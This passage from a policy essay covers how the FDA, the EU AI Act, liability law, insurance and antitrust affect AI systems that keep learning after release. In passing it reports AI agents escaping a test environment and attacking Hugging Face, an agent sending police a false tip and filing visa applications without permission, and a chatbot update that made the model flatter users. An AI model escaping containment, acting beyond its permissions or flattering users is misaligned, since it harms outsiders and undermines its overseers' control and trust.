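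The update also involved no learning from use. IMVARIA trained the new model on the same group of patients as the old one, and the improvement came from a different design and extra information about each patient. The new model was no better at finding the hardest cases, those in patients whose lung capacity was still good, where both versions found only 11.8 per cent. Researchers have also used a version of Fibresolve to predict patients' risk of death. Selling it for that purpose would presumably need a new application, because a plan cannot change what a device is for.

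### How many devices have plans

Few makers have used this option. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found that only 43 of 794 AI devices the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4 per cent) had a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, which used a different sample, gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7 per cent).

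Devices that learn continuously are rarer still. In November 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorized any AI device that adapts in use, according to Healthcare Dive. In October 2026, *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reported that makers still generally lock their models once a regulator has authorized them. By then the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 AI devices, as The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports.

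Updates were slow before plans became available. Among 416 devices approved up to mid-2023, Wu and colleagues found 101 that had been updated, a median of 17 months after the previous approval. At one version every five hours, Cursor would produce about 2,500 versions of its coding model in that time. Manufacturers reported retraining only six of the 416 devices on new data, though they reported changing the model in another 22 without saying how.

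The approval process may not be the main reason for this. Makers went through the same process to add features, and 55 devices gained a new task, such as finding fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist. Wu and colleagues conclude that makers earn more by advertising new features than by improving a model that hospitals already have. Retraining also requires new images and experts to label them.

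The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of regulators from several countries, acknowledged in August 2026 that plans make the first application more complex for both makers and regulators, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Suppose preparing a plan takes as much work as two ordinary applications. It would then save work only for a maker that expects to make at least three of the planned changes. Wu and colleagues estimate that only about a third of devices ever receive an update, so a plan would not save work for many makers. More makers might plan frequent updates if updating had always been easier. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues did not identify what was holding makers back.

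### The objection that approval freezes products

Some firms argue that the whole system is too slow for AI. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian radiology software company, asked the FDA to let makers skip the usual review for some types of product if they already had an approved one. It called the existing routes to market "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company says that AI helps with only about 1 per cent of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe and Asia, and blames regulation. Harrison.ai would have gained from the exemption, and its comparison does not separate the effect of approval rules from differences in how hospitals pay for software.

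The RSNA, a society of radiologists, replied that the exemption would cover new products as well as small changes to old ones. The FDA refused the request in April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited uneven performance, the danger of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Firms can therefore still bring products to market, although the rules may discourage them from improving those products.

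Most AI devices reach the US market through a test of whether they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. Kim (2026), a legal scholar, argues that this test does not suit machine learning and that the FDA, by relying on it, is failing in its duty to keep medical products safe. If Kim is right, replacing the rules would matter more than loosening them.

There is too little evidence of harm to settle the dispute. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review that found 943 reports of adverse events involving 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. A gradual loss of accuracy does not count as an adverse event, so a locked model that gets worse this way may lead to no reports. Makers have not tested most cleared AI devices for their effect on patients' health, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Nobody therefore knows how many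 patients the slow pace of updates has harmed or how many it has protected from bad updates.

Better monitoring could help with both problems. Afdideh and colleagues built a program that checks whether new patients' measurements differ from those a model was tested on. In a test on records from two hospitals, checking 500 patients at a time, it detected every switch from one hospital's patients to the other's, with no false alarms. A hospital that received such a warning could ask for an update or stop using the model. But the program cannot detect when the same measurements begin to mean something different, for example because a new treatment has changed how a disease progresses.

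### The EU's rules on continued learning

The EU's AI Act deals with continued learning more directly. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, as well as AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside safety assessment.

Article 15 concerns feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. Suppose a lender's program has records of 20 borrowers from one district, 3 of whom did not repay. It estimates the risk there at 15 per cent and refuses everyone from the district, because its limit is 10 per cent. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the program is turning away good customers, and the lender never collects the repayment records that would correct the estimate. The shop's greedy algorithm failed in the same way, but here the people turned away bear much of the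 loss.

Firms that supply such systems must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. One remedy would be to lend to a small, random share of the applicants the program would refuse, so in this case a safety rule could give a firm a reason to explore more.

Under Articles 3 and 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a "conformity assessment", which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and must pass another after a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the firm did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the firm fixed in advance and recorded in its technical documents do not count as substantial modifications.

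This exemption resembles the FDA's plan but is much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a firm must define future changes. If the lender writes only that it will retrain the program each month on new repayment records, it cannot be sure this is enough. Makers of medical AI must also satisfy the EU's medical device law, which has no matching concept of substantial modification. The burden of a new assessment also varies. Firms can assess most high-risk systems outside regulated products themselves, which involves paperwork but no wait for a regulator, whereas many medical devices must be assessed by an outside body.

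Articles 57 and 60 allow supervised trials before a system goes on sale. Under Article 57, each country must have at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a firm develops and tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for harm to others.

Article 60 covers tests in real conditions outside a sandbox. The firm needs an authority's approval for its test plan, but where national law allows, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. A test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The firm must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which rules out trials with irreversible results, such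 as letting a program permanently reject job applicants. Unlike the FDA's plan, these two articles provide for something close to safe exploration, though only before release.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of these rules have no practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postponed the main high-risk requirements, including Article 15. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new timetable. In the table, "stand-alone" systems are those not part of a regulated product.

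| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Feedback loops (Article 15) | Applies to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028 |
| New assessment after a substantial modification (Articles 3 and 43) | Not itself postponed, but it depends on requirements that start on the dates above |
| Sandboxes (Article 57) | Countries have until August 2, 2027, to set them up |
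| Testing in real conditions (Article 60) | In force since August 2, 2026 |

Until December 2027, firms can sell a stand-alone high-risk system without meeting the main requirements, so few have much reason to ask permission to test one first under Article 60.

The delay also gives firms a reason to avoid redesigning older systems. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules generally don't apply to a system that was on the market before they took effect, unless its design then changes significantly. A firm that starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 could avoid the rules for years by not redesigning it. A rival that significantly redesigned its own program would have to comply, even if the changes made it safer.

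### How approval affects competition

Approval rules, like trading controls and driving permits, can remove much of the advantage of skipping safety checks, because every firm that sells the same kind of product must follow them. The FDA's rules apply to all device makers that sell in the United States, and the AI Act covers foreign firms that sell in the EU. But rivals may sell similar products that fall outside the rules. US law does not treat software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" as a medical device if it is unrelated to disease. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the FDA has recently taken a lighter approach to some wellness and decision-support software. A firm could describe its app as a wellness product and update it freely, while a rival that claimed to detect disease would need approval.

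Of these rules, the FDA's plan rewards safer learning the most. The FDA says more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of planned changes. Suppose two makers each have an improvement ready every six months, a new application takes six months to prepare and clear, and only one maker has a plan. That maker can release each improvement as soon as it passes the agreed tests, while its rival is always one version behind. In the race model, precautions slow a firm down, but under the FDA's plan a firm that invests in good tests can move faster. The low number of plans suggests that this advantage has not yet been worth much to most makers.

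Large firms can bear the costs more easily. Assembling a set of 300 patients with confirmed diagnoses costs about the same whether a maker serves ten hospitals or a thousand. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, but their count cannot include firms that were put off applying. The AI Act helps smaller firms by generally letting them use sandboxes for free. Even so, a maker that sells worldwide may need several plans, because regulators differ on whether to accept them and what they can contain.

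Tests agreed in advance can also miss a new kind of fault, as OpenAI's tests did with its flattering update. A system like the FDA's would have caught that fault only if OpenAI or the regulator had thought of it beforehand. The system's limit on which changes a plan covers might have helped more. Training on users' thumbs-up ratings was a new method, so OpenAI would have had to apply for approval before releasing the update unless a plan already listed that method.

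Neither set of rules requires approval for updates to the products that learn fastest. Kuaishou's advertising system and Cursor's coding model are not medical devices, and the AI Act does not normally treat such products as high-risk. The Act places separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, but it does not require a regulator's permission for each update. These companies can decide for themselves how long to test a new version and how many users should try it first.

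## Liability, insurance and agreements between rivals

The products that learn fastest need no regulator's approval, but their makers may still take care if they have to pay for the harm those products cause. Making firms pay, which economists call pricing harm, leads them to weigh injuries against profits like any other expense. Otherwise, they have a financial reason to ignore the injuries.

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm can learn in two ways. Unsafe learning earns it 8 and causes other people harm worth 20. Safer learning earns it 4 and causes harm worth 2. If the firm bears a share f of the harm, it prefers the safer way when

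4 − 2f > 8 − 20f,

which is true when f is above 4/18, or about 22 per cent. Now suppose that safer learning is also slower and loses the firm 5 to a rival. The left side becomes −1 − 2f, and the threshold rises to 9/18, or 50 per cent.

| Share of harm the firm bears | Unsafe learning | Safer learning, no rival | Safer learning, loses 5 to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 4 | −1 |
| 30% | 2 | 3.4 | −1.6 |
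| 50% | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| 100% | −12 | 2 | −3 |

With a rival, the firm may lose money whichever way it learns. Under the example's assumptions, it would lose even more by not learning at all, because it would fall further behind. The rival gains the 5 that the firm loses, so safer learning is still much better for everyone combined.

A firm rarely bears all the harm it causes. If half of the people injured win compensation, and it covers 60 per cent of their losses, the firm bears 30 per cent of the harm. That share is enough to make the firm careful if it has no rival, but not if being slower than a rival costs it 5. A firm's assets also limit what it can pay. The harm of 20 might be an average, such as a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster costing 2,000. A firm worth 600 would again bear only 30 per cent of that disaster, even if every victim were awarded full compensation.

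### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts often judge this by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. In the example, safer learning costs the firm 4 in earnings, or 9 if a rival takes customers, and prevents harm of 18. A firm that learned the unsafe way would therefore be negligent. A careful firm would pay nothing, and its victims would bear the remaining harm of 2.

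Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is responsible if the animal hurts someone, even if the owner took precautions.

If courts could see exactly how a firm had learned, negligence would work at least as well as strict liability in the example. The firm would choose the safer way of learning once it expected to pay 20 per cent of the harm without a rival, or 45 per cent with one. These thresholds are slightly lower than under strict liability because a careful firm pays nothing under negligence. But a victim would have to prove which checks the firm skipped, and firms keep those records private. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the system caused the harm.

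The two rules also differ in how much learning they encourage. Suppose a careful firm could run one more batch of trials that would earn it 1 and cause harm of 2. Under negligence it would run them, because it has taken reasonable care and so would not be liable for the harm. Under strict liability it would not run them if it expected to pay for the harm in full. Negligence therefore mainly affects how safely a firm explores, while strict liability also affects how many trials it runs.

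By October 2026 this had become a political issue. AI agents had acted on outside systems without permission in a series of incidents, which Kahn links to growing support for strict liability. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asked whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposed three changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues for strict liability on grounds of fairness, since it would shift risk from society to the companies that seek vast revenues.

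Kahn also lists objections. Strict liability might not work, might discourage companies from releasing open models, and might lead AI companies to enter their customers' businesses. The second objection makes sense because a developer that publishes a model can't monitor or recall the copies. The third is presumably that a developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run the service itself and keep all the profit.

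The Trump administration also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expected this to cause conflict over who pays. How courts divide liability affects how careful each company is. If the developer pays for 40 per cent of the harm and the business using its model pays for 60 per cent, the victims are fully compensated, but a developer with a close rival still pays less than the 50 per cent needed to make it careful. It would become careful only if its business customers demanded a safer model or made it share their losses.

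Neither rule helps when nobody knows that harm has occurred. Kahn describes an internal Anthropic agent that tried to fill in US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The applications were incomplete and the police system treated the tip as spam, so neither had much effect. But Anthropic told the governments only months later, apparently because it had only recently found the incidents in its logs. The White House then ordered leading AI companies to disclose known incidents of this kind immediately and help the affected organisations repair any damage. Such an order makes companies bear some costs that victims would not have known to claim.

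### What injured people have recovered

Liability has already made some companies pay for failures on the road. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the 2018 crash in Tempe. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Cruise settled with the woman its car dragged in San Francisco for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports. That was several times its federal penalties but a tiny fraction of what General Motors had spent on Cruise.

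A Florida jury went much further in August 2025. In a 2019 crash, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot software had killed a woman standing beside a parked car and badly injured her companion. The jury valued their losses at $129 million and assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility, or about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond what its victims lost. Tesla's total was nearly twice the victims' losses, and the company contested the verdict. If one crash in four led to such an award and the rest led to nothing, a firm would bear about 47 per cent of the harm on average. That would be enough to make it careful in the example without a rival, but slightly too little in the example with one.

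Claims over chatbots are at an earlier stage. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, 2026. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that harmful products were safe. They also allege that it did too little safety testing between releases, and they cite its models' flattery as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. Also on October 14, the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four private suits, adding to about a dozen earlier ones.

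These cases could show whether a company has to pay for harm caused by what its product learned from users' approval. The cause will be difficult to prove. OpenAI changed several things in the April 2025 update that made its model flattering, and a family would have to show that the resulting behaviour, rather than the person's existing illness or another version of the model, caused the injury.

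A successful claim is also worth little if the company has no money. Kahn's newsletter noted in October 2026 that Character.ai, a chatbot company that several families had sued, had filed for bankruptcy. People with claims against a bankrupt company usually share what remains with its other creditors.

### How the EU treats products that go on learning

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive falls between negligence and unlimited strict liability. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or is supplied online.

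A court judging a product must consider the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. According to the directive's preamble, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. This defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a substantial modification within the maker's control, or if the maker did not supply an update needed for safety. A company whose model changes every five hours therefore can't escape liability by showing that the first version was safe.

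The directive also makes it easier for injured people to use a company's records. If they have a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. These rules matter for exploration because a victim rarely knows that they were in a trial, let alone which version they received.

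A maker could still avoid liability for some trials if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although individual countries may restrict this defence. The maker's own uncertainty about what a trial would do is not enough. If the maker ran the trial to resolve that uncertainty, a court might well conclude that a simulator or a smaller test could have found the fault.

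The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to personal property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car could claim without having bought anything from the maker. The directive doesn't cover business losses such as an advertising budget wasted by a bidding program or harm from an AI agent's attack on a company's servers, so businesses still depend on contracts and each country's other laws for these. A separate EU proposal would have made negligence claims over AI easier, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

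The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, so they have not yet influenced any case. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. But the new directive's preamble treats a product as released again when an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it. Unlike firms with older high-risk systems under the AI Act, a company that keeps rebuilding its product can't rely on an early release date to avoid the new rules.

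### California's case against OpenAI

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July incident in which the company's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* presents the attack as the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety. The case could test that claim, because a court can make a company produce records that researchers never see.

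So far, these are mostly the state's allegations and not a court's findings. That the attack took place and that OpenAI's agents carried it out is not in doubt, since OpenAI gave it as a reason for its August pause. The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI:

- removed safeguards from models during training and experiments, while assuring the public that it kept those tests under strict control;
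- missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it;
- broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its containment was too weak;
- admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

The last allegation would be the easiest to verify, because it concerns a statement that OpenAI made to the state's own office. But the complaint does not define each loss of control in its opening account, and 80 minor lapses would be less serious than 80 attacks. The first allegation also needs care, because a laboratory may have to switch off a model's refusals to find out how dangerous the model could be. Doing so is reasonable if the test environment is secure, so the case depends more on the containment and monitoring than on the decision to switch off refusals.

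California attributes the attack to OpenAI's pursuit of growth. Even if the state proves all its claims, it will have shown that OpenAI put speed first, but not that it did so because of rivals. If the case reaches discovery, internal messages in which OpenAI weighed a delay against a competitor's release could provide that evidence.

The lawsuit also concerns research systems rather than products that learn from customers, but it is relevant because the agents' experiments imposed costs on outsiders. The California Attorney General argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from "AI companies' unsafe experiments". Ordinary liability seldom covers such spending, since people who buy better defences and avoid an attack have no injury to sue over.

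California seeks civil penalties and court orders, not compensation for victims. The state's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which would not affect a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either penalty, because it would bind the company regardless of what its rivals did.

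### What insurers will cover

Insurance ensures that victims get paid even if the firm can't afford it, but it can also make the firm less careful. In the example without a rival, a firm legally liable for all the harm chooses safer learning if an insurer charges 20 for unsafe learning and 2 for safer learning. If the insurer can't tell the two apart and charges 11 for either, the firm chooses unsafe learning, which leaves it with −3 rather than −7. Insurance therefore supports safe learning only if the premium or the terms depend on what the firm does.

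Many insurers are trying to avoid the risk instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some of its policies, covering almost any use or development of AI. Policies without such clauses may leave it unclear whether AI-related losses are covered. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, warns that insurers did not design conventional policies for AI agents and that disputes may already be forming. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, calls for government action to build an insurance market that would speed up the use of AI.

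An exclusion could make a wealthy firm more careful, because it would have to pay for accidents itself, but a small firm may operate without cover and leave its victims unpaid. California addresses this problem in one industry by requiring companies that test self-driving cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. That amount would pay for many single injuries but only a small part of the losses in the Florida case.

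Some insurers sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did at first. In Armilla's example, a chatbot that once gave correct answers 95 per cent of the time falls to 85 per cent. Such a policy suits a product that changes over time, but only if the measured score reflects the harm. The update that made OpenAI's ChatGPT too flattering did well in automated tests and with users, so it might never have counted as a decline.

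The terms on updates matter most for continuous learning, because an insurer that assesses one version may cover a different one. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that emerged in 2025, combines insurance with a safety standard that requires new technical tests at least every quarter. At Cursor's pace, a coding company would release more than 400 versions between two tests. The insurer would have to rely on the company's own checks for nearly all of them, or require a new assessment after certain kinds of change, much as the FDA does with medical devices.

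There is little public evidence on whether premiums fall when an AI company adds safeguards. Insurers need past losses to estimate how much a longer test or a faster rollback is worth, and most AI products have short histories and change quickly. Driving risk is easier to price because crashes are common and insurers have recorded them for decades. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half its usual rate per mile while the company's Full Self-Driving software was in control. It expected prices to fall as the software improved. The discount goes to the driver, so it rewards Tesla for safer updates only indirectly, by making its cars cheaper to own. That reward also depends on Lemonade judging the software's safety correctly.

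Insurance against the largest risks may not be available at any price. In November 2026, four groups sued five AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* reports that Anthropic warned investors, before selling its shares, that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. If so, requiring insurance would not solve the problem of a firm that can't pay. In a 2024 paper, Weil suggested charging for such risks earlier, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases where the same failure could have caused a catastrophe. If an accident costing 10 also carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm worth 50,000, a court could add 50 to the award, so the company would pay for the risk even though the disaster had not happened. Courts would find that chance very hard to estimate.

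### Refunds for failed experiments

Large platforms' standard terms often rule out refunds for customers who bear the cost of a company's trials. Google's advertising terms let the company run tests that affect advertisers' prices, rankings and results "without notice or compensation". OpenAI's consumer terms have limited its total liability to $100 or what the customer paid over the previous year, whichever is greater. The EU's directive overrides such limits for the injuries it covers, but it doesn't cover an advertiser's lost budget.

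ByteDance's Chinese advertising platform, Ocean Engine, has offered more protection. When an advertiser's cost per sale or sign-up rose more than 20 per cent above its target early in a campaign, the platform refunded the excess, provided the advertiser met conditions such as not changing the campaign's settings too often. This gives the platform a reason to prevent large failures while its program is learning, but little reason to limit ordinary exploration. In Alibaba's live trials, exploring with plain random noise raised advertisers' costs per unit of value by about 4.6 per cent, far below the 20 per cent that would trigger a refund.

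Refunding those smaller losses should be practical. A platform can't tell what one advertiser would have earned without the trial, but a randomised trial measures the average loss, and the platform could credit everyone in it with that amount. In Meta's two-week bidding trial, where performance fell by about 0.5 per cent, an advertiser that spent $10,000 would receive about $50. The platform would then have a reason to avoid trials whose likely benefits were smaller than their cost to advertisers. No major platform appears to offer such refunds. Advertisers may not notice such small losses, and a platform with few strong rivals has little need to attract them with better terms.

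Such contracts protect only the people who sign them. A delivery company testing faster routes could refund every late parcel and still pay nothing to a pedestrian its drivers injured.

### Agreements between rivals to slow down

Rivals could also deal with competitive pressure directly by all agreeing to be careful. In the pricing example, a firm risks losing 5 because its rival may learn faster. If both firms reliably commit to the safer way, neither loses the 5, and the share of harm each must bear to stay careful falls from 50 per cent back to 22. Liability at 30 per cent would then be enough. Askell and colleagues had this kind of cooperation in mind. Competition law restricts it, however, because firms can use the same methods to keep prices high or products poor.

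On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development so that safety could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to the lawsuit that followed. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They seek to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

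The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow government waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that this sequence shows the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

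The plaintiffs object to a private agreement that makes progress slower than it would be under competition, so that subscribers get less for their money. They do not dispute that the safety concerns are real, and they accept that any company may slow down on its own, but they argue that safety should not depend on self-serving deals between powerful companies. A 1978 Supreme Court decision is a useful precedent for them. The court rejected engineers' claim that a ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, and held that safety could not justify an agreement to avoid competition itself.

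Past cases support some of this suspicion. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government case accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. In both cases, the authorities objected to cooperation that had held back pollution controls.

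The four companies had not commented when Huamani reported the suit. They could argue that answering an essay in public doesn't create an agreement, since rivals often reach the same conclusion separately. OpenAI's first pause, for example, came before the essay, and the company gave its own agents' behaviour as the reason. Even if there was an agreement, a court would have to decide whether it concerned the pace of development or only shared safety work, such as exchanging test methods. The plaintiffs also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The companies could cite the same statement as evidence that competition was preventing each of them from being careful.

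The suit seeks an injunction and treble damages, or three times the plaintiffs' losses. No court appears to have ruled on the claim by early December 2026, less than three months after the filing. If it succeeds, companies could face a larger penalty for agreeing to be careful than for many of the accidents they were trying to prevent. If a slowdown reduced the value of a $20 monthly subscription by 5 per cent, ten million subscribers would lose $120 million over a year, and the companies would owe $360 million.

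Congress or the government could settle the question by granting an exemption, but that looks unlikely. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. According to the headline, the administration called this "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted protection from new competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption from competition law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request a ruse, but proposes a way to structure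 safety talks in the meantime.

Companies may not need an exemption for much of this work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, one long-standing American law limits private claims to actual instead of triple damages when companies notify the government of a joint research venture. Under the plaintiffs' theory, an agreement to hold every product update for a day of testing would be risky, because it would delay improvements for all customers. An agreement to share a test for flattery would be much safer, because each company could still release updates whenever it chose. Such sharing could have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when Anthropic already had such a test.

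An agreement also does not bind firms outside it. Kahn noted that the plaintiffs did not sue Meta, which said in October 2026 that its Muse Wonder model had reached the frontier. If four firms slow down and a fifth doesn't, each of the four can still lose customers to it and again face pressure to cut back on safety.
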